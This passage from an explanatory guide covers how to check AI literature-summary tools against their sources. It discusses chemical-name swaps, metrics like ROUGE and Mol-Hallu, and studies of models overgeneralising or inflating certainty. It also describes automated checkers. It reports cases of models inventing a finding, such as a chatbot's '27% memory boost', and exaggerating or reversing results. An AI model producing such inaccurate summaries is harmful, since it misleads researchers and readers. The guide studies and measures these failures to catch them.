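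**Creatine and creatine monohydrate.** As with the ester, the first blocks of the keys don't match, but here it's because the monohydrate's key includes the water. NCATS and PubChem both give the monohydrate its own number. Without the water, the two structures are the same, and NCATS lists creatine as achiral, so it has no separate mirror-image form.

Calling creatine monohydrate "creatine" is harmless in most summaries. Many papers use "creatine" throughout and mention the monohydrate only in the methods section, so a tool that writes "creatine" is following the source. The checker can label the claim "supported" and note the exact form. The distinction matters for claims about an amount of pure creatine, how well the powder dissolves or keeps, or how the monohydrate compares with another form. For example, in a trial of the monohydrate against creatine ethyl ester, "creatine" could mean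 either one.

How much two keys differ doesn't indicate how serious a mix-up is, because the harmless pair has entirely different first blocks and the pair with the dosing problem has the same one. Changing a single atom scrambles the whole first block, so the checker can only test whether blocks match exactly.

### Why similarity scores miss a swapped name

Developers often test summaries by scoring how similar they are to the source or to a summary written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, for example, count shared words and phrases. These scores take little computation, but a wrong chemical name barely changes them.

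The basic form of ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with the source, can rank a summary that names the wrong chemical above a correct one. Suppose the abstract includes the sentence "Creatine ethyl ester did not improve recall versus placebo", and one tool summarizes it as "Creatine did not improve recall versus placebo". All seven of the summary's words are in the source, and they make up seven of the source's nine words. ROUGE combines these two shares into a score of 0.88 out of 1. Another tool's summary, "Memory was no better with creatine ethyl ester than with a placebo", is correct but scores 0.38 because only four of its 12 words are in the source.

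Other scores use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence. These scores would be fairer to the second tool, because "memory" and "recall" have similar embeddings. But a model learns embeddings largely from the words that appear around each word, and related chemicals appear in similar sentences. Creatine and creatine ethyl ester are therefore likely to have similar embeddings too, and the rest of the sentence outweighs any difference between them.

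In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala (2026) compared six such scores, including BLEU, ROUGE and two based on text embeddings, on three models' descriptions of 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. They concluded that none of the six provides information about factual accuracy. In one example, a Llama model identified acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, as formaldehyde, and the text got a perfect score for grammar. Cook and Masala instead extract statements about structure, such as "contains a hydroxyl group", and use RDKit to test them against the molecule. This catches false descriptions of a known structure, but it can't show whether a summary is faithful to its paper, because a true statement about creatine would pass even if the paper was about the ester.

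Li, Lv and colleagues designed Mol-Hallu, a score that focuses on scientific terms. It identifies them using a dictionary of 97,219 terms for structures, properties, uses and natural sources, and compares them with a reference answer and a description of the molecule. A term in the reference answer gets full credit, and one that appears only in the description can get partial credit.

The score then combines the match on scientific terms with the match on ordinary words:

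precision = g × (match on ordinary words) + (1 − g) × (match on scientific terms), where g = 1 − √(wrong terms ÷ all terms)

If no term is wrong, g is 1 and only the ordinary words count. If one term in four is wrong, g is 0.5 and the two parts count equally. If every term is wrong, g is 0 and good phrasing adds nothing to the precision score. Mol-Hallu combines precision with recall, which measures how much of the reference answer the text includes. A higher Mol-Hallu score means fewer errors, despite the name.

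In one of their examples, the reference answer was that a compound comes from the plants *Sorbus cuspidata* and *Calceolaria dentata*. The faulty answer was the same sentence with the plant names replaced by "pentahydroxy" and "benzoate", which are pieces of chemical names. It scored 78.9% on BLEU and 86.4% on ROUGE, but 43.3% on Mol-Hallu.

A completely wrong answer can still get a middling score. In a second example, a model replaced all four important terms in a sentence about reactivity and still got 66.1%, compared with more than 92% on the older scores. The dictionary also covers little beyond small molecules, and the method needs a reference answer, which someone checking a new summary rarely has.

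Mol-Hallu's bigger limitation for substance errors is that it checks which terms appear, but not which finding each belongs to. If the description mentions both creatine and creatine ethyl ester, a text that swaps them can still get credit for either name. A count of substance errors from the comparison of keys and findings avoids this problem and is easier to interpret than any of these scores.

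## Checking that the finding was not invented, reversed or exaggerated

A claim can name the right chemical and still misreport the finding. Changing every "creatine" to "creatine ethyl ester" in the creatine answer would correct the chemical name but not the errors about recall and sleep.

To find such errors, the checker can compare the claim with the source on seven points, one at a time. Medical researchers already use the first four to describe trials: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The other three are the result's direction, size and degree of certainty.

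### Comparing seven fields

The claims in this table are invented, and so are the details of the full paper on the creatine ethyl ester trial. "The supplement" means creatine ethyl ester.

| Field | What the paper contains | Faulty claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 adults aged 18 to 35 | The supplement speeds up everyone's reactions | Not stated |
| Intervention | 5 g a day for eight weeks | A single 5 g dose speeds up reactions | Not stated |
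| Comparator | Reaction time fell by 12 ms with the supplement and 4 ms with placebo | Reaction time fell by 12 ms more than with placebo | Contradicted |
| Outcome | No measure of sleep | The supplement raised sleep quality by 15% | Not stated |
| Direction | No improvement in recall versus placebo | The supplement improved recall | Contradicted |
| Size | A fall of 12 ms, from 250 ms | Reaction time fell by 12% | Contradicted |
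| Certainty | The supplement "may" speed up reactions | The supplement speeds up reactions | Not stated |

Filling in the paper's side before rereading the claim helps keep the tool's wording from influencing what the checker looks for. A claim will often leave some fields empty, because a summary has to be shorter than the paper. An empty field matters only if the missing detail would limit the claim. Omitting "aged 18 to 35" matters because it makes the result seem to apply to more people. "Double-blind" can be left out without making the supplement look better.

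A summary tool changes the finding if it rewrites "did not improve recall" as "worsened recall" or "has no effect on recall". All three sound negative, but the first does not mean that recall got worse, and it does not rule out a small effect, which a trial of 60 people can easily miss.

Certainty covers both cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and the kind of evidence. A randomised trial can show that a supplement cut reaction time, but a survey that measures everyone once can usually show only that people who take it react faster, which may be because they are younger.

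Some errors affect the whole claim. A tool may report a study's aim as its result, which Elicit found in a test described in the next section. It may also treat a topic mentioned only in passing as the paper's subject, as happened with the Spanish plume.

### Two documented cases

In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude answered that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that he and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one for people with mental health needs and one for refugees and asylum seekers. They analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change.

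Claude's summary took only the topic of poetry from the study and invented the finding's outcome, direction, size and certainty. The study was qualitative, so it had no effect size to report, and it didn't look at memory. Claude also got the year wrong. Illingworth noticed only because the paper was familiar, and remarks that a figure such as 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the paper's text or was working from memory, which matters when judging a tool that retrieves its sources.

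A quick look at the study's design would have exposed this error, because any percentage improvement in a summary of a qualitative study is suspect. Illingworth now sees fewer invented findings and more exaggerated ones, such as a correlation presented as a cause or a limitation presented as a key finding.

In the second case, the publisher Elsevier added AI-generated questions and answers to its own website, directly below the abstract of a paper by Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student. The paper was about radioactive particles left by British atomic tests in Western Australia's Montebello Islands. Williams-Hoffman discovered the additions in March 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025), one answer said there were three measurements, when there were 51. The AI had apparently confused the study's methods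 with those of earlier research cited in the paper.

Three measurements would have been far too few to support the paper's conclusions. Williams-Hoffman said that a paper in the field with only three samples would go in the bin. A small error in one entry of a summary can make a reader dismiss a sound finding, even if the summary reports the finding correctly. Searching the paper for "three" might not have caught the mistake, because the team had collected its samples from three locations. A checker also has to confirm what the number refers to.

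The correction took several weeks and many messages, and Elsevier later deleted the whole section without telling Williams-Hoffman. A spokeswoman told Times Higher Education that the answers came from a short trial "with human oversight". Elsevier had labelled them as AI-generated, linked to the sources and encouraged readers to verify the content. This left the checking to readers, and the spokeswoman didn't explain why nobody had told the author. A colleague of Williams-Hoffman found similar mistakes in an AI summary of a paper on bushfires, and the journal never answered the complaint.

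### Reversed and null results

When a study finds a null result, meaning no clear difference, an AI summary can report an effect that the study didn't find, or keep the result but make it sound encouraging. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a test of how language models report statistical analyses, distinguishes changes in the factual claim from changes in tone alone. It also records whether the model made a negative or null result look better than the data allow. A checker can make the same distinction. If a study found no clear difference in recall, "recall improved" gets the label "contradicted", while "recall showed a promising trend" needs a note about what the paper measured.

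Models can also get the direction of a finding wrong when they combine several studies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares AI agents' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize medical evidence. In one wrong-direction example, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, "a powerful intervention" against cardiovascular disease, supported by "high-quality evidence". The agents also tended to merge separate findings for different outcomes and groups into one broad conclusion, which leaves out any null results.

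The researchers inspected only a small number of conclusions by hand, so their examples don't give an error rate. An agent can also disagree with a Cochrane review because it misread the papers it found or because it found different papers from the review, so the comparison doesn't directly test faithfulness. There seems to be no good estimate of how often literature-summary tools reverse a result in a paper they were given.

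The checker can first list every outcome for which the paper reports no difference, then see whether and how the tool's summary reports each one. A checker who started from the summary would miss any outcomes it left out.

### How often summaries widen a claim

Exaggeration is much better studied than reversal. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half of them from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 covered the full text of 100 clinical studies.

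The researchers looked for three markers of a generalised conclusion:

- **Generic statements**, which describe a whole category without a number or other limit. "Parental warmth is protective" is generic, because it doesn't specify which children or how many.
- **The present tense.** "The treatment lowered blood pressure" describes one study, while "the treatment lowers blood pressure" sounds like a general truth.
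- **Advice to act.** One abstract said its results supported using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease. In a model's summary, the diet "should be considered" for them.

Two specialists checked the texts for these markers. A third, who didn't know which texts came from a model, rechecked 100 of them. Agreement was good, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95.

Scientists generalise too. More than half of the 200 original abstracts had at least one marker, though only 20% of the medical ones did. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 medical abstracts had a marker. The "accuracy prompt" was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means the researchers didn't test that combination.

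| Model | Simple request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, for comparison | 20% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

The models rarely narrowed a claim. When given the simple request, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

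The researchers counted six of the ten models as significantly different from the original abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 may not belong among the six, because its p-value of 0.047 is above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis. The Claude models weren't significantly different, and the researchers recommend them for summaries. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't fully support that advice, because markers appeared in twice as many of its summaries as abstracts, and the difference only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064).

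#### Asking for accuracy made it worse

The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate changed most, from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that improved. A different prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They didn't test this explanation. Another possibility is that the models applied "accuracy" to the facts but not to tense or scope.

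Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, helped more. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most users of literature-summary tools can't change this setting.

#### The comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full articles, the researchers also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

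News reports often describe the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", as does the study's own abstract, but odds aren't probabilities. Suppose 30 of 100 expert summaries contained a generalised conclusion. The odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the models, or about 68 of 100 summaries. The models would then generalise a little more than twice as often as the experts.

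The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, so a short summary can avoid widening the claims. But these experts were writing for specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

#### One widened claim, field by field

In one example from the study, LLaMA 3.3 left out most of the details of a trial's results. The trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. They took 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week, with or without other diabetes treatment, and the drug had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease.

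The summary kept the population and the main outcome but left out the dose, the placebo, the 26-week period and the null result on body mass index. The model also added that the drug is safe, which the original conclusion didn't claim. The seven fields show which details a doctor would need to restore, whereas the three markers would record only that the summary had become more general.

### Is a reasonable inference an error?

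In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Matt Grawitch objects that this method counts many harmless sentences as mistakes. His main complaint is that a summary can fail even if it contains only what most readers would reasonably infer from the study. An abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, and researchers go further in their discussion sections. People also expect a summary to explain what a result means. On this view, some of the measured "bias" is just the difference between how abstracts and summaries are written.

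Another of the study's examples supports the objection. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain type than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT wrote that the results suggest that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The tense changed, but few readers would understand the study differently.

Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They accept that science depends on generalising and that a general statement can be justified. But they judged summaries against the original text, not on whether the wider claims were true or well supported, because someone who asks only for a summary hasn't asked the model to extend the findings. The researchers who wrote the original may also have deliberately avoided the broader wording because they lacked the evidence for it.

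The results for full articles weaken the point about cautious abstracts, because the odds of a generalised conclusion were still 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles themselves. But Grawitch is right that the study can't separate a serious exaggeration from a trivial one.

A checker has to judge a summary against its source, so a wider claim can't be labelled "supported" just because it sounds reasonable. The checker can still treat the three markers differently. A change of tense is a reason to recheck the population and certainty, and is an error only if one of them has changed. New advice to act is more serious, because it depends on costs, harms and alternatives that the study may not have examined.

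### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Peters and Chin-Yee paper itself, and the same generalisations didn't reliably appear. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and a test on one paper can't show that the problem has gone away. Two larger studies from 2026 cover parts of the experiment.

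#### From association to cause

Calvin Isch and colleagues studied 194,631 articles on cross-sectional research, which measures people at a single time and generally can't show what causes what. They reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 that 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). Language models could make this worse by dropping cautious words from their summaries and presenting findings as causal when the articles described only associations.

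Silicon Canals, a news site, describes an experiment in which researchers removed all causal language from abstracts and gave them to GPT-4.1. Its summaries still contained causal claims 89.8% of the time. In a second experiment, people who read the rewritten abstracts added causal claims in 49.6% of their summaries. The researchers warn against using the two experiments to rank people and models.

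A second experiment compared GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 articles each. When the prompt asked for plain language or for the findings' real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When the prompt asked for caution, the rate fell in every model except GPT-4.1, to an average of 5.0%. Illingworth mentions another 2026 study, of six models and 100 articles, which also found that instructions can reduce causal exaggeration.

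This seems to conflict with the accuracy prompt that backfired in 2025, but the two tests used different models, gave them different instructions, and looked at different errors (causal claims in one, generic statements and changes of tense in the other). The safest conclusion is that asking for cautious wording can help, while a vague request for accuracy may not. Someone using a literature-summary tool could ask it to keep the paper's hedges, name the population, and not turn an association into a cause. They would still need to check the answer, because these tests used models directly and not inside such tools.

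The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania page by the group behind the causal-language study, warns that models can adjust a summary to the user's attitudes. It is therefore safer to ask "Did the supplement affect recall?" than "How much did the supplement improve recall?"

#### From "may" to "is"

In the other study, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked for a paraphrase of each, or a version in the style of *The New York Times*. A sixth model, which wasn't told which text was the original, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders, because such judgements can depend on which text comes first.

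| Model | Certainty changed in paraphrase | Certainty changed in news version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (small version) | 48.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 (small version) | 60.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% |

These figures include changes in both directions, but most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the news versions, Claude and Gemini often used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which make a tentative result sound settled. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the paper's verbs.

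The 129 people who judged certainty in 240 of the pairs often disagreed, with agreement of only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single verdict. The models tested were mostly small, and the strongest current models may do better.

Instructions reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. The changes became more common when the model always chose the most likely next word, which has much the same effect as a temperature of 0. Peters and Chin-Yee, however, had found that a temperature of 0 helped, so a low temperature doesn't reliably prevent exaggeration.

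Repeated rewriting can make a claim sound more certain. When Claude paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A tool that summarises each paper and then summarises the summaries can drop a "may" at any stage, so the checker should compare the final sentence with the paper, not with the tool's notes.

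### What an abstract can reveal

Readers can use a paper's abstract to catch errors in any detail it states, such as a wrong number, a dropped "may" or a population broader than the one studied. But if the summary reports a result that the abstract doesn't mention, such as better sleep, readers can't tell from the abstract alone whether the tool invented it.

Exaggeration is especially hard to catch when an abstract omits the comparator. If an abstract says only that "reaction time fell by 12 ms" with a supplement, and leaves out the 4 ms fall with placebo, a checker who reads only the abstract can't reject the claim that the supplement beat placebo by 12 ms.

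Checking a summary against the abstract may also miss exaggeration, because the abstract itself may state the finding more strongly than the rest of the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate about 14,000 papers from eight journals on how strongly they stated their main result. In six of the journals, including the chemistry journal *Molecules*, the model rated the claim as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. The exceptions were the humanities and social sciences journals. No person checked the ratings, since the aim was to see how a model would read the papers, and all eight journals belong to one publisher.

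The problem is worst for null results. Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look more effective than the results show. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a figure of about 60% for trials with no significant difference in their main outcome, and notes that spin can lead even experienced doctors to rate a treatment as more beneficial.

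Suppose the creatine researchers had designed their trial to test recall, found no effect, and focused the abstract on reaction time. If a tool reported only the faster reactions, every field of its claim would match that abstract. Giving the tool the full paper might not help, since Isch and colleagues found no evidence that summaries of full texts used less causal language than summaries of abstracts. The checker can catch the switch by looking up the main outcome in the methods section or, better, in the trial's public registration, if the researchers registered it before they had any results.

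## Using a language model as the checker

The experts who labelled claims from Scopus AI took about seven minutes per claim. At that pace, one person would need seven hours to check a text with 60 claims. The program in *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) needs about 11 minutes for a manuscript of that size, and it spends most of that time finding and downloading the cited papers. But an automated checker passes some bad claims and flags some good ones, so the number of errors it reports can be far from the number in the text.

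### Factored Verification

Two researchers at Elicit developed an early checker for summaries of papers. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, described a method with four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims.
2. For each claim, a model estimates the probability that the source supports it.
3. The program multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the whole summary is right.
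4. It flags the summary if the product is below a threshold.

For the second step, the researchers gave GPT-4 the source and the claim, followed by the word "Supported:", and used the model's probability that the next word would be "Yes". They couldn't see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they had it write out its reasoning with quotations and then answer yes or no, which they counted as 1 or 0.

In describing the fourth step, George and Stuhlmüller write that they class a summary as hallucinated if the product is "greater than" the threshold. This must be a slip for "below", because a high product means that every claim is probably supported.

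The third step uses this formula:

P(summary is right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a summary has ten claims and each has a 0.95 chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. So even when every claim looks safe on its own, the summary has about a 40% chance of containing an error.

That figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely. George and Stuhlmüller assumed this for simplicity, but it's doubtful. A model that mistakes creatine ethyl ester for creatine will probably repeat the mistake in every claim that names the substance. The true chance of a perfect summary can be anywhere from 0.50, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.95, if the ten claims are all right or all wrong together. When errors cluster, it is higher than the product.

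Multiplying the claims' probabilities also gives longer summaries lower scores. Twenty claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, give a product of 0.36, so a threshold that suits short summaries will flag many long ones. The expected number of errors is easier to defend, because calculating it doesn't require assuming that errors are independent. Ten claims, each with a 0.05 chance of error, give 0.5 expected errors whether or not the errors tend to occur together.

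George and Stuhlmüller first tried the method on HaluEval, a test that pairs each document with one faithful summary and one that contains a subtle error. With it, GPT-4 classified 76.2% of 4,000 summaries correctly, barely more than the 75.5% it scored when reasoning about each summary as a whole. ChatGPT improved more, from 61.2% to 71.2%. It scored only 63.3% when it had to list and check all the claims in a single answer, so most of its improvement came from checking each claim separately.

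### The test on 200 real questions

The researchers then took 200 questions that people had typed into Elicit and the abstracts of eight papers for each question. Four models summarised the abstracts and cited a paper for each claim. To save money, the researchers treated every sentence as one claim, checked only sentences with a citation, and gave the checker only the abstracts that the sentence cited.

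One of these shortcuts, skipping sentences without citations, could hide an error about which substance was studied. The paper illustrates the task with a question about creatine and cognition. Its sample summary first says that creatine may help, then cites one study for a result on creatine ethyl ester and another for a result on creatine. The summary's opening sentence treats the ester result as evidence about creatine, but the checker would skip that sentence because it has no citation.

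The table shows the results. ChatGPT here is the GPT-3.5 version.

| Model | Errors per summary, reported | Errors per summary, adjusted | Summaries with a reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.62 | 54% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 83% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.57 | 87% |

The adjustment comes from an inspection of about 100 claims that GPT-4 had checked. The researchers agreed with GPT-4 every time it passed a claim, but with only 66% of its flags. They therefore multiplied every reported figure by two thirds, which lowered GPT-4's figure from 1.26 errors per summary to 0.84.

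The adjusted figures could still be too low, because the calculation removes false alarms but assumes that the checker missed nothing. According to a blog post about Elicit's *Factored Verification* project, people at first missed over half of the true errors and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. When GPT-4 wrongly passed a claim, its reasoning would have led them away from the error. If a summary has ten claims and one in 20 of those that GPT-4 passed was wrong, these missed errors alone would add about 0.4 errors per summary, and people inspecting 100 claims could easily overlook them.

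The comparison between models is also rough. ChatGPT alone judged the Claude summaries, while the figures for the other two models average the results from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two-thirds adjustment came only from GPT-4's flags, so it may not suit ChatGPT's. GPT-4's row also seems to contain a small error. The appendix gives 1.55 errors per summary with GPT-4 as the judge and 0.84 with ChatGPT, which average 1.20, not the published 1.26. The published figure matches the average of 1.55 and 0.97, but 0.97 belongs to ChatGPT's summaries. With 0.84 instead, the adjusted figure would be 0.80.

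Many of the errors were subtle. Some summaries credited a claim to two abstracts when only one supported it, slightly exaggerated a finding, or implied a link between two separate findings. Others presented a study's aim as its result. For example, one summary stated that Propper (2002) found GP fundholders, British family doctors who managed their own budgets, secured shorter waiting times for their patients. The abstract states only that the study investigated whether they did, so the claim is "not stated".

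Hiring people to find such errors didn't work well either. George and Stuhlmüller's contractors, who lacked expert knowledge, agreed on only 38% of unsupported claims.

All four models date from 2023, so their error rates are now out of date. Elicit has continued to use models as checkers, and in July 2024 it published a post on "auto-evals", its own model-based tests. In late 2025, Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model was 96.5% accurate at answering questions about papers and extracting data from them, but that only 62% of the claims in its longer reports were well supported. A tool can therefore do well on one task and much worse on another, so a checker needs testing on the kind of text it will check.

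### Revising a summary with critiques

A checker can also help correct a summary. In Factored Verification, the model writes a short critique of each sentence and decides whether the abstract supports it. If any sentences are unsupported, the program collects their critiques and prompts the model to revise the summary to address them, without changing anything else.

After one revision, the adjusted number of errors per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4, from 0.62 to 0.49 for ChatGPT, from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2, and from 1.57 to 1.24 for Claude Instant. The real improvements were probably smaller, because the models that wrote the critiques often also counted the remaining errors.

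When GPT-4 criticised its own summary as a whole and then revised it, the reported errors rose by 37%, from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. Elicit suggests that a model asked to correct itself this way may "correct" statements that were true. The prompt's request for "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback probably contributed, since a model that has to write a long list of faults may invent some. It is safer to ask the model to check one sentence against one abstract, with "supported" as an acceptable answer.

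Every sentence of a revised summary needs to be checked again, including those that passed before, because the model rewrites the whole text and may change parts that the critique didn't mention.

### Checkers from 2025 and 2026

Newer checkers use better models and often read full papers, but their scores depend heavily on which kinds of errors the test contains. *FaithLens* (2025), which describes a low-cost checker that explains its verdicts, gives Factored Verification as an example of a method designed for one task and warns that such methods transfer poorly to others. Errors in summaries tend to be slight distortions of the source, whereas a tool that searches first may produce text that disregards and contradicts the sources it found.

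#### RefVerifier

RefVerifier is for people who review manuscripts. It finds each sentence with a citation, downloads the cited paper if a free copy exists, and has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read the full text and pick out the relevant passages. The model then labels the claim "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information", and explains the label.

Mocan and colleagues tested the labelling step on four datasets that have only three labels, none of them "partially supported". They counted that label as "supported" in the lenient score and as "not enough information" in the strict score.

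| Dataset | Errors it contains | Lenient accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Clear contradictions written by people | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | Contradictions written by a model, often with an obvious "not" | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | Real citation errors in biomedical papers, including weak support and oversimplification | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | Artificial errors, with only short excerpts as evidence | 66% | 39% |

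The best result is for the easiest errors. Citation-Integrity is closer to what a checker of real summaries would face, and the two scores there are 40 points apart. So for at least 40 of every 100 claims, the model answered "partially supported" when the human label was "supported". The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether "partially supported" counts as an error.

These scores also apply only when somebody has already found the right passage. On 100 claims from Citation-Integrity, the model judged about 72% correctly when given the passages from the dataset, but only 59% to 64% when given the three passages an earlier version of the program had found. Telling the model to reason longer made almost no difference. Smaller models scored between 59% and 65% with the right passages.

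In a complete run on eight manuscripts, RefVerifier gave the same label as a human annotator to 71% of the 145 pairs of a sentence and a cited paper. In most disagreements, its label was again the more cautious one, "partially supported" where the person had chosen "supported". In a separate test, it could download only 58% of 992 cited papers, and 35% of those in biomedicine, so someone with journal access would still need to check a large share of citations.

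#### BibAgent

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to reserve the large model for hard cases. The program ranks the paragraphs of the cited paper, keeps the best three, and slides a window of three sentences across them. For each window, a small model estimates the probabilities that the text supports and contradicts the claim. If either probability exceeds 0.9, the program accepts that verdict. Otherwise it adds the sentences around the claim and tries again. If the result is still unclear, a large model answers several times. The program accepts the majority answer if it has at least 60% of the votes, and otherwise reports the claim as undecided.

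The test, MisciteBench, has 6,350 sentences that cite papers incorrectly. The 254 cited papers come from every field in a standard journal index. GPT-5 scored 92.1% when it read the full paper and 98.8% when it used BibAgent. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 96.8% to 100%. BibAgent also processed 45% to 79% less text.

A checker that scores 100% can still make mistakes. Each system had three attempts at each sentence and succeeded if at least one attempt identified and correctly explained the error. A checker that succeeded on 60% of single attempts could therefore score 94%, if its attempts were independent. A model also wrote the errors, although experts reviewed them. Because every sentence in MisciteBench is wrong, the score doesn't measure how often BibAgent would flag a correct one.

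If the cited paper is behind a paywall, BibAgent collects what later papers say about it and compares the claim with the majority view, giving more weight to well-cited papers. It needs at least six of these later papers. With GPT-5, this method scored 80.3% on the simpler errors, compared with 36.2% for a web search. It can point out suspicious claims, but it doesn't check them against the paper itself, so it can repeat a widespread misunderstanding, as Li, Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

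#### Results on a tool's own claims

Li, Palfi and colleagues used their claims from Scopus AI for a competition in 2025. The best of 11 teams scored 0.62 on F1 when the task was to assign one of three labels. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.47 when the task was to name one of eight specific types.

All the test claims came from the harder half of the dataset, where an expert and a language model had disagreed. In that half, the first expert marked 105 claims as leaving out critical information and the second marked 79, but they agreed on only four. A checker can't score well on omissions if the people who write the reference answers disagree about what counts as one.

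By contrast, *SciTrue* (2026) reports 96.2% accuracy on Ho and colleagues' claims about tables and figures, using a combination of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The examples in that test come in pairs, and the program used the pairing, which a checker of ordinary summaries can't do. The SciTrue team also found that the order of the published examples revealed the labels, and corrected for it. Someone comparing checkers should look for such leaks before trusting a very high score.

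#### Looking inside the model

The checkers described so far read only the finished text. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what happens inside a model as it writes a citation number. One part of a language model, called attention, moves information from the source documents to the word being written. Another, the feed-forward network, adds knowledge from training. FACTUM's four scores measure how closely the citation matches the documents the model is attending to, how much attention goes to the first token of the text, how strongly the feed-forward network changes the result, and whether attention changes it in the same direction.

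On reports by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, FACTUM caught 69% of the bad citations, but only 33% of the citations it flagged were bad. It had a 73.7% chance of ranking a random bad citation as more suspicious than a random good one (an AUC of 0.737), compared with 50% for guessing. In the smaller of the two models tested, good citations were those in which the two parts agreed. In the best detector for the larger model, the parts contributed different information, so a detector tuned on one model may fail on another.

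The reports summarised general documents, not scientific papers. The method also needs access to the writing model's internal activations, which users of a commercial tool don't have. It is more useful to the companies that build such tools, as a first warning that takes little computing.

### One set of answers, five error rates

A checker's sensitivity and specificity determine how far its reported error rate can be trusted. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. A strict checker usually has high sensitivity and low specificity, and a lenient one the reverse.

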